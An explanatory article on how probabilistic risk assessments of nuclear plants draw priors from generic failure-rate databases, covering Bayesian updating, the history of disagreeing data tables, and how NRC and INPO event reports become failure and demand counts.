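# Generic failure-rate databases and operating-experience programs as sources of priors for probabilistic risk assessment

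## What a risk assessment needs from a failure-rate table

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses the failure records of a complex installation's parts to estimate how often the installation will have a serious accident. Engineers apply it mainly to nuclear power plants, where serious accidents are too rare to count at a single site. They can count more common events, such as losses of outside power or failures of a standby generator to start, and a PRA combines those numbers into an accident frequency. One plant seldom has enough failures to supply the numbers, so analysts start from generic data, which combine failure records from many plants, and adjust them using the plant's own record.

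The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, developed its first probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) in the 1970s. The NRC divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Reactor analysts assess the consequences in stages, which the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016) describes as three levels. A Level 1 PRA estimates how often the reactor core suffers damage. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 estimates the health effects and economic losses. Uncertainty grows with each level. Equipment failure-rate tables are used mostly in Level 1.

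### A small accident model

The plant and numbers in this example are invented. After a shutdown, an electric pump has to cool the core for eight hours. The pump normally draws power from the grid. If the grid connection fails, two standby diesel generators start automatically, and either can run the pump alone.

The loss of grid power is the initiating event, the upset that starts an accident sequence. Suppose it happens 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. Suppose also that each diesel has a 0.02 chance of not doing its job and that the pump has a 0.002 chance. The analyst now asks what happens next, one system at a time: does at least one diesel supply power, and does the pump run? The branching diagram of the answers is an event tree, and two of its paths end in core damage:

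- Both diesels fail: 0.04 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000016 per year.
- At least one diesel works but the pump fails: 0.04 × 0.002 = 0.00008 per year, near enough.

Adding the two gives 0.000096 per year, or about one accident in 10,400 years. A real Level 1 PRA repeats this for every initiating event on its list and adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

The 0.02 for a diesel needs an explanation of its own, and a second diagram, the fault tree, supplies it by listing the ways in which the diesel can let the plant down. It may fail to start (0.005). It may start and then stop, at a rate of 0.001 per hour, which over eight hours comes to 0.008. Or it may be in pieces on the workshop floor when the grid fails, because mechanics are servicing it. That last item is unavailability for test or maintenance, and a value of 0.007 corresponds to about 61 hours a year. The three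 add up to 0.02. (Simple addition is slightly wrong for probabilities, but with numbers this small the error hardly matters.)

Errors in some inputs change the result more than errors in others. If the true figure for the pump is twice the assumed one, the value for the second path doubles. The same error in the figure for a diesel quadruples the value for the first path, because the calculation multiplies by that figure twice.

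Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 also assumes that the two diesels fail independently, but the same bad fuel or the same wrongly set relay can stop both. If one in twenty failures of a diesel also disabled the other, that alone would give a probability of 0.001 for losing both, two and a half times the 0.0004 from multiplication. The NRC notes that analysts pay particular attention to such shared failures, and they need separate data for them.

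### Failures and exposure

The inputs above come in different units. The 0.005 is a probability per demand, meaning each time the diesel has to start. The 0.001 is a rate per hour of running, which the analyst multiplies by the required running time to get a probability. The 0.04 is a rate per year. Each estimate needs a numerator, the number of failures, and a denominator, the number of demands, hours or years in which a failure could have occurred, which risk analysts call the exposure.

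Real counts show the problems that arise without it. The NRC's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (2007), which analysts usually cite as NUREG/CR-6928, gives these figures for American plants in 1998–2002. The last column is calculated by simple division.

| Event | Failures | Exposure | Failures ÷ exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diesel generator fails to start | 98 | 24,206 demands | 0.0040 per demand |
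| Diesel generator fails in its first hour under load | 61 | 21,342 demands | 0.0029 per demand |
| Diesel generator fails after its first hour | 50 | 59,875 hours | 0.00084 per hour |
| Standby motor-driven pump fails to start | 104 | 82,137 demands | 0.0013 per demand |

The diesels and the pumps had similar numbers of failures to start (98 and 104), but the pumps had more than three times as many demands, so a diesel was about three times as likely to fail on a given demand. We can also use the table to check the invented plant. For an eight-hour run, the three diesel rows give a failure probability of 0.0040 + 0.0029 + 7 × 0.00084, or about 0.013, which happens to be what the example assumed before maintenance.

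The right measure of exposure is not always obvious. A diesel that fails to start may have broken three weeks earlier while it stood idle, in which case the natural denominator is idle time. The choice affects the estimated benefit of testing. If idle diesels break at a constant rate λ and staff test them every T hours, the average chance that one is broken is about λT/2, so testing twice as often halves it. Extra tests bring no such benefit if the act of starting causes the failures. The NRC report uses probabilities per demand, mainly because plants had collected the data that way, and explicitly does not claim that this is the better model.

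Exposure for initiating events is usually measured in reactor critical years. A critical year is a year of operation with the chain reaction running, so a plant shut down for a quarter of the calendar year accumulates three quarters of a critical year.

### What counts as a failure, and of what

A count also depends on two definitions. One is the failure mode, the way an item fails. "Fails to start" and "fails to keep running" are different modes of the same diesel, with different exposures and often different causes. The table splits running failures again at the one-hour mark, with a rate of 0.0029 in the first hour and 0.00084 in each later hour. A single hourly rate would be too low for the first hour or too high for the rest. Not all analysts make this split. In the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, which measures how well plants keep up their safety equipment, first-hour failures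 count as failures to start. Someone who took a start probability from one scheme and a running rate from the other could count first-hour failures twice or leave them out.

The other definition is the component boundary, the rule for which parts belong to the item. In the NRC report, a diesel generator includes the engine, the generator, the output circuit breaker and the local control circuits, but not the cooling water supply or the room cooling. The report lists the sequencer, which connects equipment to the generator in a set order, as a separate component. The NRC's work on common-cause failures, those that affect several components at once, includes both the sequencer and the room's ventilation in the diesel generator's boundary.

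That difference can be large. The sequencers failed twice in 750 demands, or 0.0027 per demand. Moving them inside the boundary would raise the diesel's failure-to-start figure of 0.0040 by about two thirds, even though the equipment would be no less reliable. That increase is uncertain because it rests on only two sequencer failures. An analyst who takes a figure from a table has to use its component boundary too, and check that the fault tree does not count the same part again elsewhere.

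A usable table therefore has a row for each combination of component and failure mode. The 2007 report has 171 such combinations for 51 types of component. Idaho National Laboratory publishes the successors to those figures on its web page *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, which covers four kinds of event: component failures, unavailability for test or maintenance, initiating events, and a small group of special cases, such as a pump having to restart partway through an emergency.

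### Why one plant's record is too short

The 225 diesels in the table's data averaged about 108 start demands each over the five years. They had 98 failures to start among them, so at least 127 had none. The 887 pumps had 104 failures, so at least 88% of them had none. The NRC reports that for many kinds of component, more than 90% of the individual items had no failures.

If a plant's diesel has started 100 times out of 100, dividing failures by demands gives a failure probability of zero. Using zero in the accident model would mean that the diesel can never fail to start, which nobody believes. A diesel with a true failure probability of 0.005 would have about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of starting 100 times in a row. Even at 0.03, the chance would be about 5%. The clean record is therefore evidence against values much above 0.03, but it barely distinguishes 0.005 from 0.001, and a difference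 of that size matters to the accident frequency.

Waiting for more data does not help much. At the industry's average failure probability, a plant with two diesels would expect a diesel to fail to start slightly less than once every five years. Collecting ten failures would take nearly sixty years, and the plant would probably have replaced its diesels by then.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

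Bayesian statistics lets an analyst combine a plant's short record with generic data. The analyst uses the generic data to set a prior, a probability distribution for how plausible each value of the failure probability was before the plant's data came in. The likelihood is the chance of getting the plant's actual record under each possible value, such as the 61% and 5% calculated above. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution updated with the plant's record.

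With the right choice of prior, the multiplication reduces to addition. For a probability per demand, the usual choice is a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. If every demand has the same probability $p$ of failure, independently of the others, the likelihood of $n$ failures in $D$ demands is proportional to $p^{n}(1-p)^{D-n}$. The exponents add, and the result is another beta distribution:

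Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + n, b + D − n).

For a rate λ, which has no upper limit, the usual choice is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the likelihood of $n$ events in time $T$ is proportional to $\lambda^{n}e^{-\lambda T}$, and so

Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + n, b + T).

Statisticians call such priors conjugate because the posterior stays in the same family. The means are a/(a + b) for the beta and a/b for the gamma. Some software, including Microsoft Excel, defines the second gamma parameter as the inverse of the $b$ used here.

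Suppose the generic prior for a diesel failing to start is Beta(1, 199), with a mean of 1/200, or 0.005. The plant with no failures in 100 demands gets Beta(1, 299), with a mean of 1/300, or about 0.0033. Its clean record lowers the estimate, but not to zero. The analyst was 95% sure that the true probability was below 0.015, and is now 95% sure that it is below 0.010. A second plant has had one failure in 50 demands, which would give an estimate of 0.02 from its own data alone. The update gives Beta(2, 248), with a mean of 0.008, which is closer to the industry's figure than to the plant's.

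One can read the prior as an imaginary test record, which explains the second plant's result. Beta(1, 199) is equivalent to one failure in 200 demands, and the plant adds one failure in 50, making two in 250. In general, the prior is equivalent to a + b demands or, for a rate, to b hours or years of exposure. Gamma(2, 2000 hours) is equivalent to two failures in 2,000 hours. If a plant then runs its diesels for 500 hours without a failure, the distribution becomes Gamma(2, 2500 hours) and the mean falls from 0.001 to 0.0008 per hour. When a plant has much less exposure than the prior represents, its estimate will stay near the generic value almost regardless of its record, but with much more exposure the estimate will end up near the plant's own observed value.

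A table of averages is therefore not enough. Beta(1, 199) and Beta(100, 19900) both have an average of 0.005, but any record one plant could produce would barely change the second. Analysts also need the whole distribution to calculate how uncertain the accident frequency is. They commonly do this by drawing a random value for each input, recalculating the model, and repeating the process many times.

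The NRC report gives a prior of Beta(1.075, 236.2) for a diesel failing to start. By the reading above, this prior is equivalent to about 237 demands, which is what an average diesel goes through in eleven years. The industry record behind it contains 24,206 demands, about a hundred times as many. The prior is deliberately given less weight than the record because plants differ. That much data establishes the industry average fairly well, but the prior has to be wide enough to cover how far any one plant may be from that average. The report also advises checking that a plant's data are consistent with such a prior before combining the two.

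## Early failure-rate tables and why they disagreed

Most of the NRC's 2007 component failure estimates came from one reporting system that covered every operating American plant. Earlier analysts used a mixture of military handbooks, expert judgement and plant records kept for other purposes. Their estimates for the same type of failure in the same kind of equipment often differed by a factor of ten. Some of the disagreement reflected real differences between machines, but much of it came from differences in how people counted failures.

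### How the tables were made

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first well-known PRA of nuclear plants. It drew its component data from 29 sources in many industries, including the US Navy, the Air Force and NASA. The NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes the method. For each kind of component, the team plotted the failure rates and chose a range that covered about 90% of the points. People with experience in reliability work or plant operation decided how much weight to give each point. The team then used the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve), which was enough to determine the whole distribution.

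The sources agreed only to within one or two powers of ten, which the team considered good enough for estimating accident risk. The team rounded its figures to the nearest half power of ten, so every median is one or three times a power of ten. The error factors (the 95th percentile divided by the median) are all 3 or 10. For example, a diesel generator's probability of failing to start had a median of 0.03 and a range of 0.01 to 0.1.

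The team then checked its ranges against nuclear experience. Utilities had reported about 700 failures and anomalies in 1972. The team kept the 303 that were relevant to safety and came from the 17 plants that had operated all year. The team had to estimate how many components those plants had and how often staff tested them, because operators had recorded reactor history "with little view toward quantitative evaluations".

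Reviewers of WASH-1400 later concluded that several of its ranges were too narrow. The 1981 risk study of the Zion plant kept the limits but treated them as the 20th and 80th percentiles. For the diesel, the chance of a value as low as the 2007 industry average of 0.0040 is about 1 in 800 under the original lognormal and about 1 in 16 under the Zion study's version.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a much larger table, IEEE Standard 500, in 1977 and revised it in 1984. The 1977 edition consisted mostly of expert opinion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which compiled 21 sources of failure data in 1988, reports that about 80% of the 1984 data came from failure statistics, and that the organisers told experts to estimate only where they could find none. The NRC's description of the 1984 edition makes it sound more dependent on opinion than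 it was. It says the edition combined estimates from over 200 experts by a Delphi procedure, in which experts answer in writing, receive feedback on the group's answers and revise their own. IEEE withdrew the standard in December 1997.

Sandia National Laboratory built another table for NUREG-1150, the NRC's risk study of five plants. Its staff reviewed 25 sources but generally took each figure from the best source instead of averaging several. They rounded means to one significant figure and error factors to 3 or 10. They used 0.03 for diesels failing to start, a figure from a single study of emergency power with industry-wide data.

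In the late 1980s, Idaho National Laboratory put such material into a computer database, the Nuclear Computerized Library for Assessing Reactor Reliability (NUCLARR). In a 1988 publication of the same name, Gertman, Gilmore and colleagues describe an interactive system that held both hardware failure data and human error probabilities. Beckjord told NRC staff in *Research Information Letter No. 169* they could get the data in reports or on diskettes.

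NUCLARR's hardware data fell into three grades:

- Category 1 held plant-specific data from PRAs whose analysts had searched in detail for failures, demands and running hours.
- Category 2 typically held failures found in reports to the regulator, with estimated demands or hours.
- Category 3 held failure-rate estimates with no supporting data.

When Idaho staff used the database for a risk study of a test reactor, they used category 1 data if there were any, then category 2, and category 3 only as a last resort. Maintenance of the database stopped in 1994.

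The Nordic T-Book was based on plant records. It now covers Swedish and Finnish reactors, but its 1985 edition, the Swedish *Reliability Data Book*, used data only from Swedish plants. The engineering company ASEA-ATOM compiled that edition from 3,575 failure reports and 60 reports to the Swedish regulator, covering about 35 reactor years at boiling-water plants and less experience at one pressurised-water plant. The company excluded start-up periods, long shutdowns and periods of poor reporting. The book also has sketches of most component boundaries, which the IAEA considered one of its great advantages.

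The compilers assumed that each component has its own constant failure rate, and fitted gamma and beta distributions to the variation across the population. The book prints the parameters, so an analyst can use them directly as a prior. For a diesel failing to start, the parameters are 0.552 and 67.7, which give the prior the weight of about 68 demands. The mean of such a distribution is an average over components rather than demands, so it can differ a good deal from failures divided by demands. Motor-operated control valves failed 22 times in 2,012 demands, or 0.011 per demand, but the published mean is 0.025.

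### The figures side by side

The IAEA's *Survey of Ranges of Component Reliability Data* (1989) plotted the values from these and other sources on about 70 charts. Most of the figures below come from its listings, and all are probabilities per demand. "Idaho" and "Oak Ridge" refer to two series of national laboratory studies, described later.

| Table | Diesel generator fails to start | Motor-driven pump fails to start | Motor-operated valve fails to open or close |
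| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WASH-1400 (medians) | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| IEEE 500, 1984 | 0.016 | – | 0.004 to 0.008 |
| NUREG-1150 database | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Idaho, control faults excluded | – | 0.0005 | 0.0041 to 0.0068 |
| Oak Ridge | 0.0029 | 0.0055 | – |
| Swedish book, 1985 | 0.0077 | 0.0014 to 0.0051 | 0.0063 to 0.0079 |
| NRC, 2007 | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | – |

The valve ranges in the IEEE and Idaho rows run from pressurised-water to boiling-water reactors. In the Swedish row, the ranges cover different pump types and isolation valve sizes.

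Excluding the 2007 figures, the highest value in each column is about eight to eleven times the lowest. The IAEA said that values across all its data differed "perhaps by up to two orders of magnitude", but did not try to explain why. A few of its entries differ by more than that. For safety valves at boiling-water reactors failing to open, one American guide implies 0.043 and another gives 0.00001, a ratio of 4,300.

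A tenfold gap matters a great deal to an analyst choosing a prior. In the hypothetical plant from the previous section, it would change the frequency of the path in which two diesels fail by a factor of a hundred.

### Two laboratories count the same kind of pump

In the early 1980s, Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge National Laboratory both estimated failure rates for American reactor components. Idaho's staff counted failures from licensee event reports, which plants must file with the NRC about safety-significant events. Using these reports let them cover the whole industry cheaply. They recorded 91 failures to start among 596 motor-driven pumps between 1972 and 1980. The reports did not give the number of demands, so the staff estimated it from the number of pumps and the usual interval between tests.

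Oak Ridge staff reviewed maintenance records at selected plants, six for pumps. The records for 95 standby pumps showed 31 failures to start that kept the pump from working. The plants supplied the number of pumps, but the staff had to estimate the number of demands.

The Idaho figure was about 0.0005 per demand and the Oak Ridge figure 0.0055, eleven times as high. Some of the gap is probably because maintenance records contain failures that never led to a reportable event, but the notes in the IAEA survey point to two larger causes.

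One reason for the disagreement is the component boundary. Idaho's 0.0005 leaves out command faults, which are failures in the circuits that signal the pump to start. Idaho also published a figure of 0.003 that includes them, about six times as high. The Oak Ridge boundary included the pump's switches and local controls, so the higher Idaho figure is the fairer comparison.

The other is the number of demands. Oak Ridge assumed that each pump started once a month, but the pumps actually started two to three times as often. Correcting for that lowers the figure to between 0.0018 and 0.0028.

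After both corrections, Idaho's figure is 0.003 and Oak Ridge's is 0.0018 to 0.0028. The corrections reduce the elevenfold gap to less than a factor of two without assuming any difference between the pumps. Oak Ridge's figure, originally the higher one, is now the lower. The close agreement may still be partly luck, since Idaho's demand counts were also estimates and unreported failures would make its figure too low.

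### Other differences in counting

The tables disagreed partly because they counted failures of different severity. Oak Ridge could sort the problems in maintenance records into catastrophic failures, degraded performance and incipient faults that would have become failures later. Reports to the regulator typically contain only the catastrophic failures. In the Swedish records, 590 of the 3,575 failure reports described critical failures, so counting every report would give rates about six times too high for a PRA, which counts the milder faults towards unavailability for maintenance instead. Some entries in IEEE 500 gave only an "all modes" total, without showing how much of it was catastrophic.

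The effect of the component boundary on the estimate varies between components. The NUREG-1150 value of 0.003 for pumps consists of about 0.0004 for the pump itself and 0.0025 for faults in the circuit breaker's controls. For motor-operated valves at boiling-water reactors, including command faults raises Idaho's figure only from 0.0068 to 0.0096.

**Hours and demands.** Some tables gave a failure rate per hour of standby, while others gave a probability per demand. The IAEA converted the hourly rates with the λT/2 formula from the previous section, using assumed intervals between tests or demands. Most of the 4,300-fold gap for safety valves seems to come from this conversion. The larger value started as an hourly rate of about 0.00002, which the IAEA multiplied by 2,160 hours, assuming the valve has to open once every six months. The two guides were also not independent, because the one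 with the higher figure had used the other's data.

Most demands on standby equipment are tests, and a test may be easier than an emergency, when a pump has to start without warning and then run for hours. In the late 1990s, the NRC compared test failures with failures on unplanned demands for several types of pump and valve, and in most cases judged that it could combine the two sets of data. Test conditions are therefore unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between tables for that equipment.

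**Medians, means and rounding.** WASH-1400 listed medians, but most later tables listed means. For a lognormal with error factor $EF$,

mean = median × $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma = \ln(EF)/1.645$.

An error factor of 3 makes the mean 1.25 times the median, and an error factor of 10 makes it 2.7 times the median. Rounding can similarly separate two nearly identical estimates by a factor of three, since on WASH-1400's scale 0.0017 rounds to 0.001 and 0.0018 rounds to 0.003.

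### Agreement between tables that shared data

Tables can also agree because they share a source. Of the eleven general sources for diesels in the IAEA survey, six give exactly 0.03. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears, because the IAEA judged that every source in its collection that did not rely fully on operating experience depended to some degree on WASH-1400.

The assessors of Sizewell B, a British reactor, had two sets of test or operating data for diesels. One gave a failure probability of 0.026 over 1,567 demands, and the other gave 0.013 over 5,500 demands. The pooled data give about 0.016. The assessors also looked at other data, including WASH-1400, and settled on 0.03.

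The rows for IEEE 500 and Idaho in the table above have a similar problem. IEEE 500 cites an Idaho summary of licensee event reports for its motor-operated valve figures, so their closeness to Idaho's own figures is almost no evidence that either set is right. An analyst who treated the two as independent would get a prior that was too narrow. The NRC reports that when its staff aggregated NUCLARR's contents for a handbook of generic data, they left some of the database out to avoid including the same data twice. The combined data then passed into other tables, including a generic database at the Savannah River Site, a US government nuclear complex, which used NUCLARR as a major source.

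Expert estimates compare fairly well with operating data. In one of the six sources, the figure of 0.03 came from experts, and the German risk study of 1979 got the same figure from a count of 24 failures in about 810 demands. The IAEA remarks that expert estimates had several times agreed very well with operating experience. But the experts had probably seen the earlier tables, so it is hard to know how much credit they deserve. Some compilers also deliberately chose cautious values. For one American guide, they compared the consensus of a two-day workshop with an existing table and always kept the higher failure rate and the wider error factor.

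### Differences in the equipment

Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. German diesels failed to start about ten times as often per demand as those in the Oak Ridge study, which had 8 failures in 2,801 demands. Chance cannot explain the difference, since the 90% intervals, each based on its own count alone, are about 0.0014 to 0.0052 for Oak Ridge and 0.020 to 0.042 for the German plants. Both sets of records date from roughly the 1970s, so the period does not explain it either.

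The German figure includes failures soon after starting. In the 2007 American data, adding failures in the first hour would raise the figure from 0.0040 to 0.0069, a factor of 1.7. If the effect was similar in Germany, a gap of about sixfold remains. It could reflect different engines, different maintenance or the particular plants Oak Ridge selected, but the published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

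Another real difference is the industry the data came from. WASH-1400's sources included chemical plants and test reactors cooled by hot liquid metal. A valve in liquid sodium may well fail at a different rate from the same valve in water, and correcting how failures were counted would not remove that difference. The age of the data matters for the same reason, since some of WASH-1400's data went back to before 1960 and components improved considerably after the 1970s.

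Failure probabilities also vary within a single plant. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, one group of motor-operated valves failed 42 times in 6,725 demands, about 0.006 per demand. Another group failed 5 times in 30. If the second group had the same failure probability as the first, the chance of five failures would be about one in a million. One study lists both groups as "valve, motor operated". An analyst who pooled them would get 47 failures in 6,755 demands, or 0.007 per demand, which is almost right for the first group but more than twenty times too low for the second.

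## How reactor event reports become counts of failures and demands

Idaho and Oak Ridge got such different figures for the same kind of pump partly because each laboratory had to decide for itself what to count and how often the pumps had started. American plants now report to a single industry database, and one laboratory turns the reports into counts. People still make judgements at several points in this process, as the path of a single failure shows.

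Suppose a standby pump fails to start during its monthly test because its circuit breaker does not close. Mechanics replace a worn part in the breaker, and the pump passes a second test. The plant's staff may then have to write two reports, one for the regulator and one for the industry's database.

### Reports to the regulator

Section 50.72 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) regulations requires plants to notify the agency of significant events within one to eight hours. The NRC's *Part 50 section 4 final supporting statement* explains that the agency needs to respond promptly and to answer questions from the public. Section 50.73 separately requires a written licensee event report for events that meet its criteria. Many equipment failures never lead to such a report, and a pump's failure in a single test may well be among them.

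These reports are much better for counting initiating events. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) describes how Idaho National Laboratory does this counting for the NRC. Its staff download new reports every week and look for unplanned reactor trips (sudden shutdowns) that began while the reactor was critical and producing heat. They then sort the trips by cause, such as a loss of outside power. Licensee event reports are their only source for these counts.

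After an unplanned reactor trip, several safety systems may have to start, and the event report can show which ones did. In component studies in the late 1990s, NRC analysts took both the failures and the demands for such events directly from the reports, so they did not have to estimate how often the equipment had been required to operate.

### Reports to the industry's database

The second report goes to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry organisation whose members include the companies that run the plants. INPO's database has had four names, and the change from the first to the second mattered most for risk assessment.

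The Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System (NPRDS) was the main component database from 1974 to 1996. Plants reported the design, operating conditions and failures of components on a specified list. They had to report complete failures and degraded performance, but reporting early-stage faults was optional. NPRDS also held the number of components and some information on how plants operated and tested them. It did not include a count of demands, so analysts estimated one from the testing requirements. In the late 1990s studies, analysts deliberately kept these estimates low, which raised the calculated failure probabilities.

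The Equipment Performance and Information Exchange (EPIX) replaced NPRDS in 1997. Its scope generally followed the maintenance rule, an NRC regulation that requires plants to monitor how well their maintenance keeps important equipment working. Each plant has its own maintenance rule programme, so the list of reported components can differ somewhat between plants. The other main change was that plants now supplied demands and running hours as well as failures. Because EPIX contained both the failures and the demands or hours, the NRC could use it for about 85% of the combinations of component and failure mode in its 2007 report.

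EPIX later became the INPO Consolidated Events System (ICES) and then the Industry Reporting and Information System (IRIS). The NRC treats all three as one continuous source. By 2014, ICES listed more than a million devices, of which about 140,000 were key components such as pumps. The rest were sub-components of these or supporting components.

### Coding the failure

The plant's report on the pump can't go straight into a failure-rate table. Plants write these reports partly to satisfy the maintenance rule and to calculate the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, and their classifications may not match those in a PRA. Idaho staff therefore reread the failure records and assign their own codes, but only for selected devices.

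When a motor-driven pump does not start because its circuit breaker fails to close, the engineer coding the event has to decide which component failed. If the pump's boundary includes the breaker, the engineer records the event as "motor-driven pump, fails to start". If not, the engineer records it as "circuit breaker, fails to close" and does not count a pump failure. The engineer also has to decide whether the fault was severe enough to count.

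A second qualified engineer checks every record, and twice a year the software picks a random sample for another review. The laboratory also groups documents by plant and date. If a pump failure appears in both a licensee event report and an INPO report, the engineer sees the reports together and is less likely to enter the failure twice.

Some failures need a further code. Suppose the mechanics also open the breaker of the plant's second pump and find the same part so worn that this pump would not have started either. According to St. Germain, this can count as a common-cause failure even though the second pump never failed. The deficiencies must share a single cause, lie within the component boundary, and occur close enough together to threaten the equipment's ability to do its job in an accident. A plant that did not open the second breaker would report one ordinary failure, so the count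 of common-cause failures depends partly on how thoroughly mechanics investigate.

Idaho staff load the records into the Reliability and Availability Data System (RADS), software that searches them and calculates failure probabilities and rates. According to the NRC's 2020 update of the industry averages, staff remove or correct demand and running-hour entries that look wrong before loading the records. They also first separate standby equipment from equipment that normally runs, and components with many demands from those with few. For the 2007 report, analysts had to make these separations outside RADS.

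Without this separation, running pumps would dominate the hourly failure rate, much as the valves with the most demands dominated the pooled figure at Oconee. A pump that runs all year accumulates about 8,760 hours, while a standby pump that runs for an hour a month accumulates 12.

Counts can be wrong even when every failure record is right, because analysts also write rules for which plants and components to include. Idaho National Laboratory revised its 2020 common-cause estimates after finding errors in these rules. One rule had wrongly included plants with only one turbine-driven emergency feedwater pump, where there is no second such pump to share a failure.

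### Where the demands and hours come from

A failed start produces a report, but a successful one usually does not, which makes the denominator harder to obtain than the numerator. The main kinds of exposure come from different places:

| Exposure | Source | Counted or estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical demands and running hours, all components in EPIX | One-time review of at least 18 months of plant experience | Estimated |
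| Demands and running hours outside tests, more important components | Quarterly reports to INPO | Counted |
| Demands during unplanned trips | Licensee event reports | Counted |
| Reactor critical years | Monthly operating reports | Counted |

For the hypothetical pump, staff might count 18 monthly tests and three starts after maintenance over 18 months. Those 21 starts average 14 a year, so the database can add 14 for each following year. If the pump is one of the more important components, the plant also reports each quarter how often it started for reasons other than a test.

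A one-time estimate of demands can become outdated because plants change how they test. If a plant moved from monthly to quarterly tests and nobody revised the estimate, the database would keep adding 12 test starts a year when there were only four. If tests were the only demands, the calculated failure probability would be a third of the true one. Such a change at one plant would barely affect an industry average, but it could seriously distort that plant's own record.

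Operating time is easier to check. Plants send INPO a monthly operating report, and the data reach Idaho through the NRC every quarter. NRC staff also phone every plant each morning for its status, and Idaho staff use this information to keep a second record of shutdowns. For failures such as leaks, which can happen whether or not the reactor is running, the NRC now uses total reactor years as the denominator. Its earlier method did not account for whether the plant was operating.

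Hours out of service for maintenance come from a separate source and follow their own counting rules. For its 2007 report, the NRC had two sets of plant records available. It used the records that supported the Mitigating Systems Performance Index because their counting rules were closer to what the risk models needed. Those records included major overhauls done while the reactor was running, which the other set left out.

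### Tests and real demands

Most recorded demands are tests. In the component studies of the late 1990s, test data from NPRDS far outnumbered data from licensee event reports, which mainly concerned unplanned demands.

The studies' finding that analysts could usually combine test data with data from unplanned demands is therefore weaker than it may sound. Suppose a kind of pump fails with probability 0.0013 in tests and has had 1,000 unplanned starts. If the probability were the same in unplanned starts, we would expect about one failure. If it were twice as high, there would still be about a 50% chance of seeing two failures or fewer. A comparison of this size could reveal a tenfold difference but would often miss a twofold one.

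For some equipment, the NRC estimates failure probabilities from actual demands rather than tests. An earlier study of relief valves, which open to release excess pressure, combined the two. The 2020 update uses only actual demands because the NRC considers them more representative of how the valves perform in place, although this leaves a smaller sample. Routine tests also do not usually require a pump to stop and restart partway through, as an emergency might, so the NRC uses unplanned demands to estimate the probability that a pump fails to restart.

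### Who may see the records

INPO supplies its data to Idaho National Laboratory every quarter under a contract with the NRC. The laboratory may publish industry averages but does not publish failure reports that would identify individual plants or events. RADS and its data are open to NRC staff and to plant operators that belong to INPO. A public version of the calculator is available without the INPO data.

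The arrangement gives the NRC detailed records for its risk models without exposing each plant's failures to the public. It probably also makes plants more willing to write frankly about what went wrong, although no one can tell from the published averages how large that effect is. But outsiders cannot check the component counts. A university researcher could recount the losses of outside power from licensee event reports, which are public and searchable back to 1980, but could not recount the 98 diesels that failed to start in the NRC's 2007 figures or see how an engineer classified each one.

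### What the plant owners criticised

Plant owners can see the records, and in 2020 the PWR Owners Group, which represents companies with pressurised-water reactors, sent the NRC a list of problems titled *Component Reliability Data Issues for Discussion with NRC Research* (2020). Kiper, Trull and Degonish (2020), three engineers at the reactor company Westinghouse, described several of the problems in detail in *Component Reliability Data Issues for Continued Discussion with NRC*. They used the NRC's 2015 dataset, which generally covered 1998 to 2015.

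The standby motor-driven pumps in the dataset ran more than would be expected of standby equipment. The 1,311 pumps had 482,206 starts and about 20 million running hours after the first hour. That is about 42 hours per start, and the average pump was running about a tenth of the time. Standby turbine-driven pumps ran for less than half an hour per start after the first hour.

The likely explanation is that the group mixed two kinds of pump. Some, such as those that spray water into the containment building, only stand by. Others also have a routine job, such as removing heat from a reactor after shutdown. Kiper and colleagues suggested separating the two kinds, but asked whether the standby-only pumps would then have too little data. Until someone separates them, the running failure rate for a standby-only pump comes largely from pumps that also do routine work.

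**Early and late failures.** Kiper and colleagues argued that the records often cannot support the NRC's split between first-hour and later running failures. In one example, a diesel generator began to leak oil about ten minutes into a monthly test. The leak grew from 224 drops a minute to a steady stream, so operators shut the generator down and declared it inoperable. The event was coded as a first-hour failure, but the engineers thought vibration had probably worn out the pipe coupling over many hours of running, and the coupling could equally have failed late in a long emergency run.

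They proposed counting a failure to reach stable operation as a demand failure and any later failure as a running failure. For diesels, they illustrated this by assuming that half of the first-hour failures belonged in each category:

| Diesel generator figures | NRC classification | Proposed classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails to start | 214 in 75,452 demands | 214 in 75,452 demands |
| Fails to take its electrical load | – | 120 in 65,993 demands |
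| Fails in first hour | 239 in 65,993 hours | – |
| Fails while running | 184 in 133,976 hours, after the first hour | 303 in 199,969 hours, all hours |
| Total probability for an eight-hour run | 0.0161 | 0.0168 |

The last row is calculated from the others. The proposal changes the total by about 4%, so the dispute over labels matters little to a PRA in which the diesel must run for eight hours, if the analyst takes all the figures from the same scheme.

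The proposal for pumps was to combine early and late running data, which would affect the two pump types differently. For motor-driven pumps, it would roughly halve the probability of a running failure over eight hours, from 0.00016 to 0.000075. The total failure probability would fall by only about a tenth, because these pumps fail to start much more often than they fail while running. For turbine-driven pumps, the eight-hour running figure would rise by about 30%. The proposal would therefore not consistently produce low failure rates, though plant owners have an obvious interest in them.

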